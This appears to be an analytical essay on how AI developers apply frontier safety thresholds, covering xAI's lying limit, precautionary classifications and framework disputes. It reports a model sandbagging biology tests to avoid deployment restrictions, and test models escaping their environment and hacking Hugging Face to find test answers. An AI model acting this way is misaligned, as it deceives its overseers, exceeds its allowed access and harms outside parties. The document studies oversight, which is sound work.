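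The other releases are evidence against xAI deliberately aiming just below its limit. A limit changes a developer's behaviour only if exceeding it has serious consequences, and when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded this one, the only consequence was a paragraph in its model card. xAI also released the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4 Fast with a lying rate of 0.63, above the limit of 0.50, although it knew of an instruction that would have brought the rate close to the limit. The same instruction would have cut the reasoning mode's rate from 0.47 to 0.21. Leaving it out suggests that xAI was not trying to minimise lying, and the limit gave it no reason to go below 0.47.

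Many models of the time scored in the same range without anyone aiming for it. Ren and colleagues list rates for nine leading models from other developers, and five of them fall between 0.42 and 0.49, including GPT-4o at 0.445 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.484. xAI's six results from 2025 do leave a gap between 0.50 and 0.63, which would be expected if its scores were bunched just below the limit. But if scores were spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.75, all six would fall outside that gap by chance about 6% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence for bunching, because the gap was noticed only after the results were known.

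xAI may instead have drawn the limit around a model it already had. The number itself is older than Grok 4's card. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave "<50%" as an example of a MASK threshold, which Grok 2 would have failed. The fate of the draft's other examples is more revealing. xAI had suggested ceilings on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including 15% on a virology test and 30% on a set of hacking challenges. Grok 4 scored 60% and 43% on those two and exceeded the other four ceilings as well. All six were gone by August, while the MASK limit, which Grok 4 met, stayed.

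xAI may have dropped the six limits for innocent reasons. It had marked them as placeholders, and the best models already scored 35% on the virology test when xAI suggested a limit of 15%. The limits may also have been meant for models with their safeguards on, whereas xAI tested Grok 4's abilities with the safeguards off. AI Lab Watch adds that a company relying on filters to prevent biological misuse has little need to limit a model's biological knowledge. Even so, xAI kept only one of these limits, and its main model already met it.

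xAI's possible explanations for the results on both sides of the limit involve trade-offs with other training goals. xAI suggested that Grok Code Fast 1 lied more partly because its safety training taught it to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. MASK counts a refusal as not lying, so a model that rarely refuses has fewer ways to avoid a lie. xAI thought that Grok 4.20 might lie less because it followed instructions better, but found that the same improvement made it more vulnerable to system prompts encouraging misuse. In a test of such prompts, its rate of cooperation was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for Grok 4.

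The evidence suggests that xAI set a loose limit, at a level ordinary models of the time already scored, and ignored it when a release exceeded it. Grok 4.1 is the only model that xAI could plausibly have aimed to release just below the limit.

### What the limit had to do with catastrophe

xAI used MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model. AI Lab Watch argues that it is almost useless for that purpose. The most worrying model would pursue hidden goals while behaving honestly whenever it might be under test, and it would pass. MASK mostly measures whether a model puts obedience before honesty when a prompt pushes it towards a false claim, which is a different failing. The blog also considers 50% far too high, especially as evasions count in the model's favour.

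Ren and colleagues make a more modest case for MASK. They argue that people need to trust what increasingly independent AI systems tell them. Models often admitted afterwards that they had lied, which suggests that the test detects real lying. Models trained with more computing power also tended to lie more under pressure, so making models larger won't by itself make them more honest. These are good reasons to measure lying, but they don't show that a model scoring 0.49 is safe to release or that one scoring 0.51 is not. xAI itself conceded that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

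### How the limits disappeared

xAI kept both limits word for word in its next revision, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* dated 30 December 2025, and repeated its promise to add thresholds on other benchmarks. It said this version complied with California's SB 53, under which xAI could have been fined if another model exceeded a limit as Grok Code Fast 1 had.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, removed the numerical limits that xAI had adopted a little over ten months earlier, along with the name MASK. xAI now assesses each model against risk tiers whose levels it does not publish, adds safety margins of unstated size, and makes an "overall judgment" based on all the evidence. The new framework takes its terms from the EU's Code of Practice and adds some duties, such as a full risk assessment at least once a year.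 Other companies rewrote their policies around the same time.

xAI probably did not need to drop the MASK limit to release its next model. Grok 4.5 appeared two weeks later with a rate far below 0.50, though only under the new scoring. In its card, xAI described the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

The change prevents outsiders from checking whether later models are below the thresholds. In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, but the framework contains no number to compare that with.

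## How do developers classify a model when tests cannot show which side it is on?

xAI's limit on lying was a number, so anyone could compare a published rate with it. Most capability thresholds are sentences instead. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, and no test score settles that. The developer has to decide, sometimes with evidence that supports either answer.

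### From test scores to a decision

Developers start with tests they can run quickly, such as exam questions, hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks. These are most useful for ruling a danger out. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it at scale. It matched a test to each skill. A model that does badly on any of the three is not classified as High, but the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls excelling at all of them "necessary but not sufficient".

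A low score rules out a danger only if the model performed as well as it can. Models often refuse to answer questions about weapons, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it checks a threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, just under the experts' 80%, but scored above them once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

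Studies of real assistance take longer. Researchers give one group access to a model and another only ordinary resources, then compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models were more than six months old when the results came out.

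For some dangers, the main evidence is the opinion of people who use the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR relied on one demanding test, in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model. It also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

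Executives then make the decision, usually after advice from an internal panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic documented in detail an executive specifically responsible for risk.

### How a model can pass every test and prove nothing

In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time one finishes.

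The problem arises from using tests designed to rule out a dangerous skill. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, might put the chance that Heron has such a skill at 20% before testing. Every model with the skill would pass the quick tests, but so would three-quarters of the models without it. The developer could therefore rule the skill out if Heron failed, but a pass would raise the chance only to 25%.

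A model could do well on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and still fail against a company with a competent security team. The hacking puzzles have known solutions and test one technique at a time. The simulated networks are less cluttered than real ones and have no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Similarly, a model that can answer questions about laboratory work in biology may not be able to get an experiment to work.

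The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model Anthropic released in February 2026, that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should either presume it has the property or find better tests. Better tests are the more satisfying answer, but they tend to be slow. A developer can presume the capability on the day of a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so for their lower thresholds.

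### Treating a model as if it had crossed

Anthropic made its first precautionary classification in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached the ASL-3 threshold, and to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

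After many tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of help with biological weapons that called for ASL-3, its *System card* (2025) reports. The tests included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire such a weapon, probing by experts, virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 safeguards and said it might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

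The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started work on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The work included more than 100 security controls and a set of classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic expected the classifiers to require only a moderate amount of extra computing.

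A precautionary classification brings a threshold's safeguards, but it may not trigger other duties that a company has tied to actually reaching that threshold. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised this possibility, asking whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise because it had only treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same for GPT-5 and its successors. These models' test results have been mixed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, beat the median expert at solving problems in virology experiments. With refusals counted as correct, it also scored 40% on a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, where an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. But it scored below the median expert on questions about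 published procedures.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated the same model below High. The model had not reached the threshold on the hacking puzzles and made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI expected a model to cross the threshold soon.

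In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. The clearest improvement was on simulated networks, where the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counts a scenario as completed if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts at a scenario has about an 81% chance of being counted as completing it.

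The other results changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency, and it had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three out of 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. Irregular found that the new model was better than its predecessor at attacking networks and slightly worse at finding vulnerabilities. The new model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

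These results support OpenAI's cautious wording, since they make it hard to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate serious attacks but don't establish that it could. OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards for this rating, though critics disputed whether it had applied all those it had promised.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, such as the one Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed, let the company report that a model is close to a safety threshold without classifying it as over. An alert is a reason to prepare safeguards, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary ratings require safeguards to be in place at release, so reporting an alert places a much smaller burden on the developer.

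### Anthropic's higher thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

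Anthropic now routinely treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities. It thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, and in July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*.

CB-2 has been harder to judge. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and in June Anthropic placed that model below CB-2 in their *System Card* (2026). But Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

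In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on two demanding scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

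Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have put it above. Without such a number, a developer can conclude that each modest improvement still leaves the model below the threshold, and Mowshowitz doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

The dispute is sharper over AI research. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another third-party summary, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling it. Because of diminishing returns, even a fourfold gain in each researcher's productivity would not double the pace of progress.

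Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below this threshold with less confidence than it had for any earlier model. It then placed Opus 5 below the threshold in July and Mythos 5.2 in November. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 release, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to company data. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, which can't show whether the company is above or below 2.

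In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The policy requires only that the faster progress be plausibly due to AI, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra also reported that Anthropic had told investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

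METR was more guarded about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either position because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

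### Pressure on the people making the call

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, has given a rare inside account of such decisions. The old policy required safeguards strong enough to resist state-backed attackers for models that crossed the next thresholds in biology and AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

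Everyone involved knew that declaring a model over the safety threshold could do extreme damage to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from it. In February 2026 Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. There was similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but had felt the pressure and wanted it gone.

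The ASL-3 safeguards, by contrast, were ambitious but achievable, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many busy teams to work on them. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial, but it kept the safeguards in place.

Karnofsky's report of pressure is credible because employees seldom volunteer that their company had a strong motive to underrate a danger. He did have a reason to describe the harm done by the old policy, since it helps justify the new one he had been pushing for since early 2025. His assurance that the pressure led to no bad decisions is weaker evidence, because people under pressure often can't tell how much it has affected them, and he was advising on the decisions in question.

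### Do developers accept a classification when they can afford it?

Karnofsky's contrast suggests that developers may accept a classification early, on weak evidence, when the safeguards are ready and affordable, but require much stronger evidence when accepting it would mean a long pause.

A developer could behave this way without misreading any evidence. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, K the cost of classifying it as over the threshold, and H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has the capability. A developer weighing cost against harm should classify the model as over the threshold when p is greater than K/H. Suppose H is $1 billion for Heron. If classification brings duties costing $80 million, the developer should classify Heron as over the threshold at any chance above 8%, and the quick tests left a 25% chance. If classification instead meant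 a pause costing $600 million, the developer would wait until the chance exceeded 60%.

Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, called for stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, regardless of what the safeguards cost. A company that demands more evidence as that cost rises has changed the rule, even if it judges each piece of evidence fairly. It may also count only the part of H that it would bear itself, which raises the required chance further.

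| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision | Safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-3, weapons | Below | Not yet in force |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons | Treated as reached | Ready |
| From July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and successors | High, biology | Treated as reached | Ready |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High, cybersecurity | Below | In preparation |
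| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as reached | Ready, but disputed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2, novel weapons | Below, with less certainty than before | CB-1 safeguards only |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, in development | Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out | Incomplete, so OpenAI paused some work |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2, novel weapons | Below | CB-1 safeguards only |
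| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated AI research | Below, disputed | No pause required |

The table fits the hypothesis fairly well up to the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted classifications without proof only when they had accompanying safeguards that caused little disruption. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Safeguards also allow a company to sell the model widely. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits them with making Fable available to all users, while organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos.

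After a developer has accepted the classification, it can further reduce how much harmless work its safeguards block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut blocks by about 85% after Fable 5's biology filters stopped too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar work in virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. It restored most biologists' access without having to reconsider whether Fable 5 had dangerous capabilities.

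The rival explanation is that the models reached the lower thresholds and have not yet reached the higher ones. It also fits the table, because a developer that sees a threshold coming will have safeguards ready when its models reach it, even if cost has no influence on the classification. OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon be High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse on the tests than GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supported OpenAI's decision.

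Astra is the clearest case against the hypothesis that companies always wait to classify a model until doing so would cause little disruption. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before all the required security was in place, which is earlier than such a company would have. The disruption was still limited, because the pause that followed covered only part of OpenAI's internal work.

For CB-2, the rival explanation is better. Plans that score 3 out of 10 for feasibility fall far short of a world-leading specialist's work, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic's procedures, reached the same conclusion as the company. The rival explanation is weaker for automated AI research. In 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. In 2026 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold, but the company continued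 to place them below it. Anthropic required less evidence for the 2025 biology classification, which placed little burden on the company.

Yet the prospect of a pause can't explain the difference, because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally before any of these 2026 decisions. The company may have been reluctant to declare that its models had doubled the pace of AI progress because of how regulators, the public or investors in its share offering might react. Or it may have read ambiguous evidence differently from METR.

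### How to tell the explanations apart

The February 2026 change, which removed the pause, provides a rough test. If fear of a pause had been holding Anthropic back, it should then have become more willing to accept that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. It still placed Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, which favours the rival explanation. The test is imperfect because Anthropic redefined the thresholds at about the same time, and because crossing one could still harm the company in other ways.

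A developer could make its classifications easier to check by publishing, before it runs an evaluation, the result that would change the classification. Anthropic could have announced, for instance, that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would count as CB-2. Outsiders could then see whether it had applied that rule or changed it, and whether it demanded stronger evidence for thresholds that trigger more burdensome requirements.

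Retesting old models would also help. Testers get better at bringing out what a model can do, so they could return to each release a year later and look for mistakes. If the burden of a threshold's requirements doesn't influence classification, developers should have made mistakes about equally often at thresholds with light and heavy requirements, and in both directions. If most of the mistakes are models wrongly placed below a threshold that would have required a pause, the pressure Karnofsky described probably affected the results.

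## How do developers and critics disagree about which duties a release triggers?

A developer and its critics can disagree about what the rules require even when the test results are known. Three disputes in 2026 were about how to interpret a few words in a company's own framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. One duty that OpenAI's framework attaches to this rating is to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action by the model itself, for "large-scale internal deployment". The framework's entry for this duty lists no other condition.

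The next column of the same table, which describes the risks, does contain one. According to that column, a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had recently noticed that its wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

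The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project itself, that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view.

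The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", so OpenAI can reasonably look to the description of the risk to see when a safeguard is needed. But the drafters wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and did not include one about autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, the document that explains why its protections are adequate. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to meet the duty by showing that a High model lacked autonomy, rather than assume so and skip the duty.

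OpenAI would have had difficulty showing this. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. In the same card, it wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI also conceded that its internal monitoring did not work in real time and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

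The company applied the High rating because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but in the same decision it omitted the misalignment safeguards because it had not found long-range autonomy. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the way it treated uncertainty about hacking, it would have been required to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the requirement.

In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In August the state opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the July incident at Hugging Face. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a subpoena served on 29 September. The department says it is also monitoring the industry's compliance, but there is no public sign that it has acted over GPT-5.3-Codex.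 The Midas Project has made a second complaint, which alleges that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Was the new Deep Think a new model?

A week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

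Google did not publish any evaluations with the Deep Think update. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Those had appeared the previous November in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* describes Google's corrected position: the gain did not technically trigger the framework, but the company would share the extra results. The same post quotes Calvin's complaint that companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that do nothing get "a free pass".

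Google had some basis for calling Deep Think a mode, having introduced it in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* as an "enhanced reasoning mode" of Gemini 3. Part of the gap between 31.1% and 84.6% presumably comes from letting a model reason for longer, which doesn't require a new model. Performance on abstract puzzles is also weak evidence about a model's abilities in weapons or hacking. However, the wording Gallagher quotes refers to performance in general, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. Google DeepMind had also published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for the previous generation.

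A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's "technical foundation". Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that for seven days the public was using a frontier model while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. This is plausible, but the shared technology doesn't prove that the two were the same model. If they were, Google's first answer was wrong, and the dispute was about facts as well as interpretation.

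Whether a release counts as a new model can change its placement, even if the thresholds and scores stay the same. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, allowed it ten minutes per hacking task and it solved 57, just below the High threshold of 60. A new mode allows two hours, and Heron solves 66. If the mode counts as the same model, the official result is still 57, and Heron stays below the threshold.

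Small updates can have the same effect. If a framework requires new tests only when an update adds at least five tasks, five updates of four tasks each would take a model from 40 tasks to 60 without a retest. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would close this gap.

OpenAI's rules partly address the problem. They cover any updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't address. Significant new features, for example, can require a fresh assessment. The rules also cover incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, which leaves open whether they cover significant gains the company expected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

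### The July 2026 incident and the Critical threshold

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and rated High, and a more capable research prototype.

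Several critics thought the prototype had reached Critical, the level that obliges OpenAI to "halt further development". Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, saying so. Johnston also acknowledged a difficulty with the wording, which gives two ways for a model to become Critical, each with several conditions.

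| Condition in the framework | What was known about the incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **First way:** working exploits for unknown flaws | The models found and used such flaws | Yes |
| "of all severity levels" | OpenAI's first statements did not say how severe each flaw was | Unclear |
| in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The main break-ins were at two companies | Doubtful |
| without human intervention | The models reportedly worked alone for days | Yes |
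| **Second way:** "novel strategies" carried out from start to finish | OpenAI wrote that models can "exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems" | Probably |
| against "hardened targets" | OpenAI had called its test environment "highly isolated" | Arguable |
| given only a high-level goal | The models had a test to solve and chose an outside target themselves | Probably |

The second way gives the critics the better case, since one successful attack could satisfy it. It is still unclear which model to rate, because the framework refers to what "a model" can do, but OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models.

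OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. It promised a review with outside advisers, and on 28 July it said that it had deactivated the prototype and had never intended to release it. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had assessed Sol as High and could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model that had not been involved. It did not mention the prototype. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, called Astra the first model the company was designating as Critical, so the prototype had not received that rating.

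OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

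Whether this amounted to halting development depends on what "halt further development" means. To someone outside the company, the phrase sounds like a stop to all work on the model. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical four days later. By then its new safeguards were in place, so the designation didn't require another stop. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

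OpenAI can reasonably defend this sequence, because it imposed restrictions as soon as it had doubts, before it had finished its evaluations, and the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. But the company also decides which safeguards are suitable. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after its doubts about Astra arose, it was still promising that update.

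### Rules written for releases

Most duties in these frameworks begin at a release, so the company must test the model and make a decision by the release date. A research prototype may never have one. OpenAI's framework does cover systems used only internally if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", and it allows the company to assess a model partway through development. In both cases, OpenAI decides whether the model qualifies.

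The July incident also happened during the kind of test a company uses to decide a model's rating. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do. It later said that those safeguards would probably have prevented the incident. A rule that adds protection only after a company has rated a model can't make the rating test safe.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. After another alert in June, staff decided the evaluation could continue. An upcoming release would have required a formal review, but the staff on call made this decision.

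The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" is also a poor fit. It suggests many employees using a finished model, but a few researchers can run many agents in one experiment. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and its monitoring did not cover all training and testing with tools. The company now requires monitoring for all such work with models at least as capable as Sol, whatever their rating.

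The law has a similar gap. The Next Web notes that the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply once a company places the model on the market, but OpenAI identified the unreleased prototype as the main cause of the intrusion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident either. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that it would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

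### Who chooses the reading

In each dispute, the company wrote the rule and interpreted it, and a stricter interpretation would have cost it money. If Heron's High duties cost $80 million, its developer saves $80 million by deciding that they don't apply, unless someone can overrule that decision. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely affect that choice, even if the developer were certain to pay it, but damage to its reputation might.

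Safeguards can require a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference (the running of a trained model) that it monitors. The safeguards in dispute in February might have required less, but the estimate shows why a company would care whether a duty against misalignment applies.

A definition with several vague conditions favours the company even more, because the rule does not apply if any one of them fails. Suppose there are four conditions, and an impartial reader is 70% confident that each is met. If the doubts are independent, the reader can be only about 24% confident that the rule applies. A company could then deny in good faith that it applies, even though each condition on its own is probably met.

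None of the three disputes provides direct evidence of bad faith. OpenAI pointed out the ambiguity in February, Google says it ran extra tests, and OpenAI accepted delays in August. The most suspicious detail is in the first dispute, where OpenAI explained what its framework meant almost ten months after publishing it, in the card for the first model to which the duty might apply.

### The case for flexible wording

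A more precise rule would not always have worked better. The EU's duties may not apply to the prototype because they depend on a model being "placed on the market", which is one of the clearest conditions in these disputes. The looser parts of OpenAI's framework, which let the company assess a model at an "appropriate checkpoint during development", could have covered it.

Exact numbers go out of date as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. If a threshold had been defined as a score on the original test, OpenAI could not have told whether the model reached it through skill or memory. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that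 OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves. Gallagher summarises a similar argument by the policy analyst Dean Ball, that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

Flexibility can also lead a company to do more. For example, OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex triggered cybersecurity safeguards that a rule requiring proof would have let the company omit.

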